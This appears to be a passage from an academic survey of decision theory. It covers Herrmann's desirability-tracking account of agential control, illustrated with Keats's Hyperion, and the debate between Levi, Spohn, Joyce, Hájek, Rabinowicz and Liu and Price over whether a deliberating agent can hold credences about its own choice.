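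Atomlessness doesn't help with acts. An agent who is certain that she will accept the job gives "I refuse the job" probability 0, even though that proposition isn't infinitely specific, so it drops out of her ranking. Joyce objects that she can then no longer compare the acts she has rejected. She might want to justify her choice by saying that accepting is better than asking for more time, which is better than refusing, and she should be able to do so even when she is certain to accept. He proposes using *Rényi–Popper measures*, which treat conditional probability as basic, so that the probability of S given B can have a value even when B has probability 0. That restores the comparisons, but it gives the agent attitudes about what would follow from something she is certain won't happen, which a strict reading of austerity forbids.

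This leads to the objection that austerity excludes useful counterfactuals. People learn by asking what would have happened if they had acted differently, but an agent that has already acted is certain that it did not act differently. Herrmann and colleagues accept the restriction and regard it as an advantage. They imagine an agent who repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one containing $100 and the other nothing, and who learns after each choice what was in both. If the contents of one pair of rooms are evidence about the next, the useful part of her thought "I should have gone into the other room" is about the next pair, and she can express that part as an ordinary conditional probability.

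They grant that this approach can't handle every counterfactual. One reader raised *counterfactual mugging*, in which a predictor tosses a coin, asks the agent for money if it lands tails, and would have paid her a larger sum on heads if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. Once she sees tails, she has ruled out the only possibility in which being an agent who pays would benefit her. If she expects more tosses, she can treat paying as a policy for the future, as with the rooms. If this is the only toss, an austere model gives her no reason to pay.

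## How an agent can tell what is under its control

In Jeffrey's framework, an agent ranks every proposition it considers possible, including many it can do nothing about. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives the example of the proposition that someone found a cancer cure a fortnight ago. Its expected utility is enormous, yet it makes no sense to tell anyone to bring it about now. A decision rule such as EDT therefore needs a list of *options*, the propositions the agent is choosing among.

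Jeffrey wrote that deliberation includes identifying one's options, but Herrmann points out that Jeffrey's theory omits this step and leaves the modeler to list the options. The framework therefore falls short of richness, because an agent's reasoning about what it can do is part of its reasoning about itself. The gap matters most for an embedded agent, which has no well-defined output channel to determine its options. Herrmann and colleagues cited this gap as an example of a problem that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework does not yet solve.

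### Probabilities that follow desirability

On Herrmann's account, an agent can tell what she controls from how her own probabilities respond to desirability. Suppose she learns something that makes one alternative more desirable. If the alternatives are rain and sunshine, this gives her no reason to think that one more likely. If they are under her control, she should now think it more likely, because she expects to choose the better alternative. Herrmann calls this pattern *desirability tracking*. It is a feature of her uncertainty across possible worlds, not of any single world, since in each world she does exactly one thing.

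To state the test, Herrmann distinguishes a proposition E from L(E), the event that the agent learns E and nothing more. E can be true without her learning it. L(T), where T is the proposition true in every world, is the event that she learns nothing new. Take a set of alternatives A₁, A₂ and so on, of which exactly one must be true. They satisfy *Strong Desirability Tracking* if for each Aₙ there is a possible learning event L(Eₙ) such that

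1. U(Aₙ | Eₙ) > U(Aₘ | Eₙ) for every other alternative Aₘ, and
2. P(Aₙ | L(Eₙ)) = 1.

In addition, any alternative that meets the first condition for a possible learning event L(E) must meet the second for that event. Here U(A | E) is the desirability of A ∧ E. In words, for each alternative, the agent might learn something given which that alternative would be best, and if she learned it, she would be certain to choose that alternative.

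Herrmann's example comes from Keats's poem *Hyperion*. The titan Hyperion is deciding whether to fight the god Apollo, whose sister Artemis may join the battle. He can ask Phoebe, the goddess of prophecy, whether Artemis will join, but Phoebe may ignore him. Herrmann gives no numbers, so suppose Artemis joins with probability 0.5, and Phoebe answers truthfully with probability 0.6, whether or not Artemis joins. Fighting is worth −10 if Artemis joins and 20 if she does not, and abstaining is worth 0.

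If Phoebe is silent, fighting has an expected value of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 20 = 5, so Hyperion fights. He abstains only if Phoebe tells him that Artemis will join.

| Artemis | Phoebe | Probability | Hyperion | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins | Answers | 0.3 | Abstains | 0 |
| Joins | Is silent | 0.2 | Fights | −10 |
| Stays away | Answers | 0.3 | Fights | 20 |
| Stays away | Is silent | 0.2 | Fights | 20 |

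His act credence for fighting is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7.

"Artemis joins" is the evidence that passes the test for abstaining. Given that she joins, abstaining has desirability 0 and fighting has −10, and if Hyperion learns that she will join, he is certain to abstain. Given only that she joins, whether or not he learns it, the probability that he abstains is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the test needs both E and L(E).

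For fighting, the evidence can't be "Artemis stays away", because Hyperion fights whenever she stays away, whether or not Phoebe tells him. "Hyperion does not fight, and Artemis stays away" therefore has probability 0, and in Jeffrey's theory it has no desirability to compare with that of fighting. Herrmann uses T instead. Before Phoebe responds, the desirability of fighting is (0.2 × (−10) + 0.5 × 20) / 0.7 ≈ 11.4, which is more than 0. If Hyperion learns nothing, he is certain to fight, so fighting is his default act. The 11.4 is higher than the 5 he expects once Phoebe has stayed silent, because his fighting is evidence that she has not warned him about Artemis.

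The test can also help choose the right description of an act. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) imagines someone deciding whether to eat a berry that may be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. "I eat a blueberry" misdescribes her option because its expected utility leaves out the risk of poisoning. Suppose a botanist takes Phoebe's place and the numbers stay the same, so the eater eats the berry unless the botanist tells her it is a tutsan. "I eat the berry" passes the test, but "I eat a blueberry" fails because, if the botanist is silent, she eats the berry but has only an even chance of eating a blueberry.

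The first condition requires one alternative to be strictly better than the rest, so an agent never controls which of two equally good alternatives comes about. Herrmann accepts this drawback. He would treat "one or the other" as a single option, with the tie broken by something outside the agent's deliberation.

### Trying

Often an agent can make an act more likely without being able to guarantee it. Jeffrey called the simplest case *trying*. For two alternatives, Herrmann's *Weak Binary Desirability Tracking* keeps the first condition and replaces the second with

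P(Aₙ | L(Eₙ)) > P(Aₙ | Eₙ).

The test uses P(Aₙ | Eₙ) as its baseline because the truth of Eₙ may itself affect how likely the act is, and the test should measure only the further effect of learning Eₙ. Suppose Hyperion only partly controls his temper. He fights with probability 0.2 if Phoebe says Artemis will join, 0.7 if Phoebe is silent, and 0.9 if she says Artemis will stay away. Given that Artemis joins, he abstains with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, and learning that she will join raises this to 0.8. Given that she stays away, he fights with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82, and learning that she will stay away raises this to 0.9.

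The strict inequality is too demanding, however. If Hyperion also fought with probability 0.9 after silence, the news that Artemis was staying away would not change that probability. He would fail the test, although he would be no worse at doing what he tried to do. The test could avoid this by requiring only that the probability never fall in such cases.

When there are three or more alternatives, Herrmann also requires that learning Eₙ not make any of the others more likely. Otherwise the best and worst alternatives could both gain probability at the expense of the middle one, leaving the agent worse off.

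It is also difficult to make sure that trying affects the world only through the act. Jeffrey's theory of uncertain learning has a similar requirement, called *rigidity*. When experience changes the probabilities of a set of alternatives, the probabilities of everything else, conditional on each alternative, must stay the same. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains that assuming rigidity for an agent's acts during deliberation means assuming that she is learning only about which act she will perform.

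The same requirement for trying would be that P(B | A ∧ E) = P(B | A ∧ L(E)) for every proposition B. This can't hold in general because B might be L(E) itself, which has probability 1 on the right and usually less on the left. Herrmann considers three replacements:

- The equation holds only for propositions that are not about what the agent has learned.
- Desirability is rigid instead of probability, so that U(A | E) = U(A | L(E)). Herrmann calls this version *surgical*.
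- Learning E never lowers the desirability of an act, though it may raise it.

The first two exclude cases in which the agent expects the information to be useful again, but the third allows them. For example, if Hyperion learns that Artemis will fight for her brother, he may want to remember it in the next war. Herrmann requires none of the three, because each describes a different way an agent might see her situation.

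### Control without a list of acts

Herrmann's most general condition, *Blackbox Desirability Promoting*, requires that U(L(E)) > U(E) for every E the agent might learn. This means the agent expects to be better off when she learns E than when E is merely true. The condition doesn't refer to alternatives, and the agent may be unable to explain how she brings about the improvement.

Herrmann writes that all the earlier versions satisfy this condition, but the original Hyperion example does not. Learning that Artemis will join helps, since it has a value of 0 while her joining has a value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−10) = −4. Learning that she will stay away does not help, because both values are 20. Silence has a value of 5, which is less than the 8 Hyperion expects before he asks. Phoebe still benefits him overall, since without her he would fight and expect only 5. It would be better to compare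 the whole learning experience with having none than to require every message to bring an improvement.

Even a corrected condition would not show that an agent controls E because, as Herrmann notes, an agent who enjoys knowing the truth also prefers learning E to E merely being true.

### A symptom of control, or control itself?

Herrmann leaves open whether tracking is sufficient for control, but then treats it as sufficient. He compares tracking with the principle of *reflection*, which requires an agent's present credence to equal the average of the credences she expects to have later. An agent who expects to learn rationally satisfies reflection, but an agent might also satisfy it by accident.

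Something outside an agent's control can also pass the strong test by accident. Suppose a hiker's guide chooses the trail, wants what is best for her, and sees exactly the weather reports she sees. If a storm corresponds to Artemis, the weather report to Phoebe, and taking the high trail to fighting, then the hiker's probabilities and desirabilities are the same as Hyperion's. The choice of trail therefore passes the test, even though the guide makes it.

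Herrmann discusses two ways to strengthen the account. The first comes from a 1929 paper by Frank Ramsey, which says that an agent's present choice is, for her, irrelevant to any past event. One could therefore require the alternatives to be probabilistically independent of the past. Herrmann finds this far too restrictive. It would exclude even Hyperion if Artemis had already made up her mind, since her decision and Hyperion's fighting are not independent. The probability that she has decided to join is 0.5, but it falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, given that Hyperion fights.

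The other is to replace conditional probabilities with causal ones, so that the agent's learning has to cause the better alternative. This gives the right answer for the hiker, because her reading the report doesn't affect the guide. Herrmann leaves the details for future work.

Tracking is also not necessary for control, at least as Herrmann defines it. Suppose that Phoebe is certain to answer. Hyperion then fights exactly when Artemis stays away. Because he never fights when she joins and never abstains when she stays away, neither combination has a desirability, and neither act passes the strong test. Yet his control is no weaker than before, and he is better informed. The weak and black-box versions fail for a similar reason. If E is true exactly when the agent learns it, the two sides of each inequality are equal.

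The test can also fail when the agent's default is cautious. Suppose Phoebe is again silent 40% of the time, but fighting both gods is worth −30. After silence, fighting is worth 0.5 × (−30) + 0.5 × 20 = −5, so Hyperion abstains. He fights only when he knows that Artemis will stay away, so "I fight" has a desirability of 20. Fighting is therefore the more desirable alternative with T as the evidence, but he is certain not to fight if he learns nothing, so the test fails.

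The natural repair, comparing the two acts given that Phoebe is silent, fails because Hyperion is certain that he won't fight in that case. "I fight, and Phoebe is silent" therefore has no desirability either. The comparison would require attitudes to an act that he is sure he won't perform, and an austere model doesn't include such attitudes.

### Joyce's Efficacy condition

Joyce, in a 2002 paper that Herrmann discusses, defines control using exactly this kind of attitude. Let dA be the proposition that the agent's deliberation ends in a decision to do A. His *Efficacy* condition is

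P(A \ dA) = 1,

where P(A \ dA) is the causal probability of A, its probability on the supposition that the agent brings dA about. An agent has a choice about A if she believes that deciding on A would cause A. Joyce held that this belief has to be causal because agency is a matter of what one's decisions bring about.

Efficacy gives the right answer in the cases where tracking fails. Hyperion believes that he would fight if he decided to, whether Phoebe always answers or sometimes stays silent, and whether his default is to fight or to abstain. The hiker does not believe that her decision would determine the trail. The condition can also hold when the agent is certain that she will decide against A, because a causal probability can be defined even when dA has probability 0.

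Herrmann objects to that last feature. An agent who is certain that she won't decide on A expects nothing in the world to depend on what would happen if she did. He thinks that by holding the extra beliefs, she claims special powers that her own theory of the world does not support. A defender of Joyce could answer that these beliefs are part of the agent's theory of the world. A person who is certain that she won't touch a live wire can still believe that touching it would shock her.

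### Options as decisions

Efficacy explains an agent's control over her acts through her decisions, which raises the question of which decisions she can make. Hedden holds that an agent's options are exactly the decisions she can make. He argues for this from three requirements: an agent must be able to take each of her options, she must believe that she is able to, and any agent with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options.

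His main example is Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it but seriously doubts that she can. If fording the creek is an option, it has the highest expected utility, because the calculation assumes that she gets across and ignores the risk of being swept away. A twin with the same beliefs and desires might be unable to ford her own creek, and it would be odd if rationality required the two to act differently. Deciding to ford the creek is a better candidate for an option, since its expected utility includes the chance of failure.

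Hedden draws on Michael Bratman's view that a person can decide to do anything unless she believes she would fail to do it even if she decided to. On that view, Jane and her twin can make the same decisions. Treating options as decisions also accounts for the effects of deciding. Hedden imagines a churchgoer who thinks that God punishes people for deciding to stay home but not for oversleeping. If she evaluated staying home instead of deciding to stay home, the option would look better than it should, because she might stay home by oversleeping and go unpunished.

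Harry Frankfurt described a demon who watches a person's brain and will strike her down if she is about to make a certain decision. Nothing in her beliefs or desires reveals the demon, yet she can't make that decision. Hedden replies that the requirements of rationality don't apply to someone whose capacity to decide is blocked. Schwarz is also inclined to set such cases aside, but he takes them to show that what an agent can decide depends on outside facts. A further problem arises if an agent merely suspects that a demon will strike her down if she is about to decide to turn left. The suspicion seems to be a reason against that decision, but the demon would strike before she could make it, so the probability that he strikes, given that she makes it, is 0.

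Schwarz also doubts that ordinary descriptions of decisions are detailed enough. He borrows Jeffrey's example of a marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle. The marksman chooses among thousands of slightly different joint positions. "I decide to shoot at the target" does not distinguish between them, and he could not describe the one he chooses.

Jeffrey's solution was to represent an option as a set of probabilities for what the agent will end up doing. A robot might have the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying where it is with probability 0.2. Schwarz asks how the robot could find these numbers. A designer can't fix them in advance, because they should change when the robot learns that the floor is slippery.

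He proposes that each internal state that can control the agent's behaviour, such as a motor command X, has a label X* in the agent's probability function. The label does not describe the command. The agent learns from experience what tends to happen given X*. The numbers in Jeffrey's options come from these conditional probabilities. When the agent chooses X*, a reliable mechanism produces X.

This explains how an agent can choose among options it can't describe, but someone still has to specify the control states and connect them to the labels. Doing that in effect gives an embedded agent the output channel it was supposed to lack. Tracking avoids this assumption because it starts from the agent's beliefs about the world.

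Schwarz and Herrmann nevertheless describe related kinds of dependence. Schwarz compares falling out of a helicopter with reaching a junction on a hike. Which way the hiker goes depends on her beliefs and desires, but the fall does not. On his definition, an agent can do something if some possible change in her beliefs and desires would lead to a decision that brings it about. Tracking tests for a similar dependence in the agent's own expectations.

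### Whether tracking needs a unique probability

An agent's preferences usually fit many probability functions, so a test that mentions probabilities might give different results depending on which function is used. The strong test gives the same result for all of them. Its first condition compares desirabilities, and Bolker's transformations preserve their order. Its second condition requires that "she learns Eₙ and does not do Aₙ" have probability 0, and the transformations don't change which propositions have probability 0. The black-box condition also gives the same result for all of them, because it only compares desirabilities.

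The weak test is less secure. Suppose an agent has an even chance of learning E if E is true, and her attitudes within E are as follows. The last column applies the transformation with a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, assuming everything outside E has desirability 0.

| | Share of E | Desirability | New share of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns E, does A | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Learns E, does not do A | 0.20 | −0.3 | 0.17 |
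| Does not learn E, does A | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Does not learn E, does not do A | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 |

At first, learning E raises the probability of A from 0.55 to 0.6. After the transformation, learning E lowers it from 0.705 to 0.66. The agent's preferences are the same, but A now fails the test.

When there are two alternatives, the problem disappears if desirability is rigid, meaning that each alternative is as desirable given E as given L(E). The transformation then multiplies the odds between them by the same factor whether we condition on E or on L(E), so the larger odds stay larger. The surgical version of trying therefore depends only on preferences, while the looser version needs a probability function from another source, such as Joyce's ranking of confidence.

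### When there is nothing left to learn

Every version of tracking relies on something the agent might still learn. Suppose she can take either ten dollars or five, prefers ten, and has no relevant information to wait for. She is certain she will take the ten, so "I take five" has probability 0 and drops out of her ranking. By Herrmann's test, she has no control over which sum she takes.

Herrmann accepts this result. He thinks an agent exercises her agency while she deliberates, when her probabilities still respond to what she learns. Once she has taken everything into account, she is certain of her act, and he finds no later moment of genuine choice. Hyperion can look back to a time when his act still depended on Phoebe's answer. The agent with the ten dollars may never have been uncertain at all, yet her act depends on her preferences as much as Hyperion's depends on his. Under Schwarz's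 definition she is able to take the five dollars, because she would have decided to if her desires had been different.

Herrmann counts an unfinished calculation as something left to learn, so an agent that is still working out which act is best can satisfy the test without new outside evidence. But the ideal reasoners in his theory are logically omniscient, so they have no unfinished calculations. Applying tracking to an agent that learns by thinking would first require a theory of probabilities for facts that logic already settles.

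## Whether an agent can predict the choice it is still making

Herrmann's account of control gives an agent credences about its own acts while it is still deciding. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), the philosopher Isaac Levi defended his view that such credences have no place in deliberation. A waiter may estimate how likely a customer is to order the fish, and the customer may have estimated it herself an hour ago. But while she is deciding what to order, Levi thinks, she should have no credence about what she will order.

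Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) distinguishes two versions of the claim. On the *weak thesis*, an agent does not give probability 0 or 1 to any of the options she is choosing among. On the *strong thesis*, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend, she gives them no probabilities at all. Both allow her to have credences about what would follow from each option. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes a related thesis about all predictors, that even one with full information about a free agent who does not choose at random can't always predict her act.

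The best-known opponent of the strong thesis is Alan Hájek. At the end of *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), he reports being highly confident, but not certain, that he will now reward himself with a glass of red wine. Herrmann points out that this credence is about a later choice, so Levi can accept it.

If the strong thesis is true, there are other credences an agent cannot have either. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. His credence that she will worry would have to equal his credence that he will go to Iraq, so he can have neither.

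The thesis is also a problem for Jeffrey's framework, which assigns a probability to every proposition the agent considers possible. Levi concludes that the framework can't be the right logic of decision. Rabinowicz thinks EDT could still work, because it only needs the probabilities of results given acts. A theory could treat these conditional probabilities as basic and leave the acts without probabilities, though it would need weaker axioms than Jeffrey's.

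### Bets on one's own act

Two of the arguments against act credences depend on the view that an agent's credences are her betting rates. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) call this view the betting interpretation in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*. Suppose an agent is equally willing to buy or sell, for $90, a bet that pays $200 if it rains. Her betting rate for rain is 90/200 = 0.45, and on this interpretation her credence in rain is also 0.45.

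Levi's betting argument is as follows:

1. An agent's credence in a proposition is her betting rate for it.
2. Suppose she can do A or B and prefers A. If someone offers her a bet on A, she has four options, since she can do either act with or without the bet.
3. At any price up to the full prize, doing A with the bet is at least as good as the other three.
4. She is therefore willing to pay the full prize, so her credence is 1 for A and 0 for B.

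For example, let A be worth 10 and B be worth 6, and let the bet pay 1 if she does A. At a price of 0.9, A is worth 10.1 with the bet and 10 without it, while B is worth 5.1 with the bet and 6 without it, so she buys the bet and does A. She would do the same at any price below 1, and at a price of 1 she breaks even on the bet. Her betting rate for A is therefore 1, even if she was undecided before the offer.

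Joyce replies that this shows only what the agent believes once she has decided. When she settles on the best of the four options, she stops deliberating, and both sides agree that she then knows what she will do. Rabinowicz and Hájek reject the first premise. A bet on her own act gives her a new reason to perform it or avoid it, so offering the bet can change the credence it was meant to measure.

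Rabinowicz also objects that the agent would not pay the same amount for the bet alone as for the bet together with doing A. Similarly, a driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he might fail to change lanes. Levi answers that A is under the agent's control, so she has no reason to doubt that she will do A if she chooses to do A and take the bet. If she priced the bet on its own, she would be treating A as outside her control and would no longer be deliberating about it.

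Spohn's betting argument, from 1977, tries to show that there is no betting rate at all:

1. If an agent has a credence for A, there is a fixed ratio of price to prize at which she finds bets on A fair. She refuses to buy at a higher ratio.
2. If A is one of her own options, she accepts a bet on it whenever the net gain, the prize minus the price, is large enough to make A her best option. Otherwise she refuses.
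3. Bets with the same ratio can have different net gains.
4. She therefore has no betting rate for A, and so no credence.

In Rabinowicz's illustration, the agent prefers B and needs a gain of more than 4 to make A worthwhile. A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 has a gain of 5, so she takes it. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of payout to cost, but its gain is only 2, so she refuses it.

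Rabinowicz and Hájek reply that this reasoning would also rule out credences about future acts, which Levi wants to keep. Suppose an agent thinks she is unlikely to give up coffee next month. If someone offers her a bet that she will give it up, and the gain is large enough, she will take the bet and give up coffee, whatever the ratio of price to prize.

Rabinowicz considers a way for Spohn's side to avoid this result. One could ask what she would pay for a bet she would forget as soon as she made it, since a forgotten bet would give her no motive to give up coffee. This fails for a present choice, because she decides on the bet and the act together and has no time to forget the bet. Rabinowicz therefore grants that if credences are betting rates, a deliberating agent has no credences about her options. He concludes that credences are not always betting rates.

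Rabinowicz also describes a way that an act credence could be measured without disturbing it. The agent commits to trading a bet on A at a set price, without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell it. Because she also has no idea how likely each is, the commitment gives her no motive to do A or to avoid it. Suppose her credence for A is 0.7 and the bet pays 100 if she does A. At a price of 60, she would expect to gain 10 by buying and lose 10 by selling. If she chooses cautiously, by comparing the worst expected results, she refuses to commit. She accepts only at a price of 70, where she expects to break even either way, so her credence can be read from that price. He admits that the method is impractical, since it fails as soon as she suspects that one side of the trade is more likely.

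Levi says he always meant his betting argument to depend on identifying credences with betting rates. An embedded agent has good reason to reject this identification, because the offer of a bet is an event in her world, and richness requires her model to include the offer's effect on what she will do.

### Whether act credences are useful

Spohn has another argument that does not depend on how anyone measures credences:

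1. A model of an agent's decision should include only beliefs and values that affect her choice and that her choices and preferences can reveal.
2. She chooses the act she likes best, however probable or improbable it is.
3. Act credences therefore do not affect her choice, and her choices and preferences do not reveal them.
4. A model of her decision should leave them out.

Jeffrey's formula is consistent with this argument. It defines the desirability of an act A as v(A)/P(A), which includes the act's probability. But if P(A) changes while the probabilities of the results given A stay the same, v(A) changes in proportion, so the desirability stays the same. Herrmann calls this role for act credences "fairly underwhelming".

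Rabinowicz replies that even if act credences were useless, an agent would need a reason to give them up. Suppose that at noon she has good evidence that she will order the fish tonight. When she opens the menu at seven, she still has that evidence and remembers her conclusion, and starting to deliberate gives her no new evidence against it. A defender of Levi might answer that the part of her mind that forms beliefs keeps the credence, but the part that makes choices can't access it. Rabinowicz asks why the mind would need such a barrier if the credence does no harm.

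Hájek also thinks that act credences can be useful. They can help an agent with little time avoid using it on an option that looks unattractive and she is unlikely to choose. He points to theories, such as those of Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius, in which an agent's credences about her acts affect how she evaluates them as she deliberates.

Joyce concedes that an agent's credences about her own acts never justify an act, since "I will probably do A, so I should do A" is bad reasoning, but he thinks they are needed to explain action. On his view, an agent's growing confidence that she will decide on A is part of what causes her to do A. Under his Efficacy condition, she expects her acts to follow her decisions, so her credences about her decisions also give her credences about her acts.

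Spohn's argument starts from a list of options. Herrmann holds that, on the desirability-tracking account, an agent needs act credences to draw up that list in the first place.

### An agent that knows it will choose rationally

Herrmann considers Levi's argument from vacuity the strongest argument against act credences. It can be stated without mentioning bets:

1. An agent knows her options, credences and values, and has worked out that one option is best.
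2. She is certain that she will choose the best option and that her choice will take effect.
3. She is therefore certain that she will perform that act and no other.
4. An act that she is certain she will not perform is not an option for her.
5. The best act is therefore her only option, and the advice to choose the best option rules nothing out.
6. Principles of rational choice should sometimes rule out an option that the agent has.
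7. An agent who uses such principles to guide her choice must therefore not predict that choice.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to carry a heavy umbrella. Carrying it has a value of −4 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has a value of −10 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. She thinks the probability of rain is 0.3, so leaving it has an expected value of 0.3 × (−10) = −3. This is better than −4, so she should leave it.

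Now suppose she knows all this about herself, and also knows that she always chooses the act with the highest expected value. She can infer that she will leave the umbrella at home, so her credence is now 1 for leaving it and 0 for carrying it. According to the principle, she should leave it. But that is the only act left for her to consider, because she has already excluded carrying it, just as she would exclude taking an umbrella she didn't own.

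The problem remains when acts are tied. If two acts are equally good and a third is worse, the agent can't predict which of the best two she will choose, but she is certain she won't choose the third. That leaves the two best acts as her only options, and the principle permits both.

Levi's solution is that an agent who is deliberating has to treat the acts she is choosing between as real possibilities and give none of them a probability. She can still predict what other people will do, and what she will do on other occasions. Levi argues that if she predicts her own choice, she can't also use the principles of rational choice to guide it. He does not claim that she would be contradicting herself.

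One response is to reject the second premise. Hájek argues that a rational agent need not be certain that she is rational. If the agent with the umbrella is only 99% sure that she will choose the better act, she gives carrying the umbrella a probability of 0.01. Carrying it therefore remains an option, and the principle rules it out. This describes real people well, but Herrmann thinks it would be a sorry result if agents could make choices only when they doubted their rationality.

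Frederic Schick showed in 1979 that the argument applies to any agent who knows what rule she follows, whether or not she is rational. Someone who knows that she always picks the first item on the menu can predict her order just as well. Skyrms and Jeffrey also recognized the difficulty. Jeffrey wrote that if an agent is convinced that A is her best option and that she can make it true, her probability for A is 1.

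Joyce and Hájek reject the fourth premise. Hájek holds that an agent who is certain she will choose red wine can still choose white. Joyce distinguishes two reasons an agent might be certain that she will not perform an act. If her umbrella is at a friend's house, she can't carry it, whatever she decides. But if her certainty comes only from her preference for leaving it, nothing outside her stops her from changing her mind. If she changed it, she would lose her evidence that she will leave the umbrella and gain conclusive evidence that she will carry it. Joyce concludes that carrying it is still a practical possibility, even though it is inconsistent with what she now believes.

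Herrmann objects that the agent is also certain she will not change her mind, so this is another special power he thinks austerity rules out. Joyce can answer, as he does about rejected acts in Jeffrey's framework, that she needs beliefs about carrying the umbrella to explain why she leaves it behind.

### Uncertainty about what one will still learn

Herrmann accepts Levi's conclusion about an agent who has taken everything into account. Until she has done so, her credences about her own acts measure her uncertainty about what she will learn.

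Suppose the agent with the umbrella is waiting for a reliable weather forecast, which has an even chance of loading before she goes out, whatever the weather. If it loads and predicts rain, she will take the umbrella. If it predicts dry weather or fails to load, she will leave the umbrella at home. Her credence that she will take it is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and her credence that she will leave it is 0.85. These credences don't interfere with her deliberation, because she derives them from how her choice depends on the forecast. Once the forecast loads, or she has to go out without it, one credence becomes 1 and the other 0.

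The same holds for an unfinished calculation if the agent can assign probabilities to the possible results. In both cases, there is no separate moment when she knows everything relevant and could still choose either option.

Both sides think this leaves something out. Levi thinks it omits the agent's use of principles to evaluate and correct her own choices. He contrasts rational agents with *rational automata*, which behave as the principles require and can predict that they will. Herrmann accepts that his agents may be only rational automata.

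Spohn is concerned with freedom. In a 2007 essay that Herrmann discusses, he treats an agent's possible acts as uncaused within her own model of the decision. He grants that someone who studies herself empirically will assign probabilities to her acts, but he thinks she can't find free will from that point of view. He also thinks an account of freedom has to support human dignity, responsibility and blame, and that the right relation between beliefs and desires is not enough to support them.

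Joyce and Hájek want to keep the idea that an agent could have done otherwise even when she was certain what she would do. Herrmann interprets such statements, like the thought about the two rooms, as advice for the next choice. His reading explains why people criticize past choices, but it does not give an agent the power that Joyce and Hájek attribute to her at the moment of choice.

Herrmann argues that Levi and Spohn preserve this moment by leaving the agent's beliefs about her acts out of the model, which violates richness, and that Joyce and Hájek do so by adding powers she never expects to use, which violates austerity. A philosopher who thinks choice requires such a moment could take this as a reason to reject richness or austerity.

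In the later paper *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012), Spohn himself includes the agent's decision in the model, as an event with its own causes and effects. He suggests that deliberating can reveal a commitment the agent already had, and compares this to someone's belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which they may hold without ever having thought about it. In Newcomb's problem, such a commitment could cause both the forecast and the act, so he recommends taking one box while still accepting causal decision theory. He admits that a commitment the agent has never thought about may sound strange.

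### The deliberating agent's standpoint

According to the abstract of *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gaps in an agent's credences would cause trouble for the foundations of Bayesian theory, which describes how credences should change with evidence. Under the strong thesis, an agent loses its credence about an act when it starts deliberating and gains a new one when it finishes, and neither change is an ordinary response to evidence.

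Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think such gaps are normal. They imagine that Agatha Christie's detective Miss Marple is 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence and spends the afternoon thinking about it. While she does, it would be misleading to say she is still 75% confident, but she has not yet reached a new figure. Any reasoner who takes time to revise her beliefs will have gaps like this, and deliberation is a way of revising beliefs about what one will do.

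This answers Hájek's worry about gaps, but it doesn't show that a deliberating agent must have a gap. To show that, Liu and Price turn to what philosophers call *transparency*. If someone asks an agent whether she believes it is raining, she normally considers the weather rather than studying her own mind. Richard Moran, whose work they draw on, distinguishes this *deliberative* way of learning what one believes from the *theoretical* way, which uses evidence about oneself as one would use evidence about another person. He thinks the same distinction applies to action. An agent normally answers "What am I going to do?" by considering what would be best to do.

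Liu and Price imagine the owner of a bed and breakfast asking a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to have it tomorrow. He answers the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. If she instead asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to have it today, the second question just repeats the first, which he is trying to settle by deciding. His phone might be able to predict his order, but it does not take responsibility for his choice, so on this view its forecast is not part of his own deliberation.

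Hájek objects that an agent usually has more evidence about herself than onlookers do, so it would be odd if they could predict her choice and she could not. Liu and Price agree that her decision gives her a special source of knowledge, but they argue that she can't also treat herself as an object of prediction while she is using it.

*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019) argues that Levi and Joyce disagree mostly about the meaning of "prediction". Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief about what one will do, so for him forming an intention involves making a prediction. Levi reserves the word for predictions based on evidence in the usual way. Joyce holds that a deliberating agent may ignore her evidence about what she is likely to do, because her beliefs about her decisions are self-fulfilling.

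Liu and Price think this last reason is not enough. They imagine a coin with "The result is heads" written on one side and "The result is tails" on the other. Whichever statement lands face up is true because it landed that way, but people can still have evidence beforehand about how the coin will land. In their view, the agent can set her evidence aside because she is settling the question by deliberating.

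Herrmann argues that a deliberating agent may not ignore any evidence, since what she learns about an act's value is also evidence about whether she will perform it. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and prediction*, uses an example from Berislav Marušić against Hájek. A runner is deciding whether to run a marathon, and she has evidence that she might give up even if she decides to do it. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction, even if it doesn't exclude it. On Herrmann's account, the runner has only partial control over whether she runs the marathon, and she needs this evidence to judge how much control she has.

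Liu and Price allow that a system could predict its own behaviour while it is choosing. They describe two machines that move left or right depending on a coin toss. One can keep reasoning while its internal coin is in the air, so it can have a credence of 0.5 that it will move left. The other has to unplug its central processor and toss that instead, so it can't have any credence until the toss is over. They leave open whether human choice interrupts prediction in a similar way. Their argument from transparency is meant to hold however the system works, but it requires defining the agent as the part of the system that takes responsibility for its choices. If the agent is the whole physical system, as it is for an embedded agent, one part can calculate the probability of an act while another part is still deciding whether to perform it.

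## How a prediction of one's own choice changes what is best to choose

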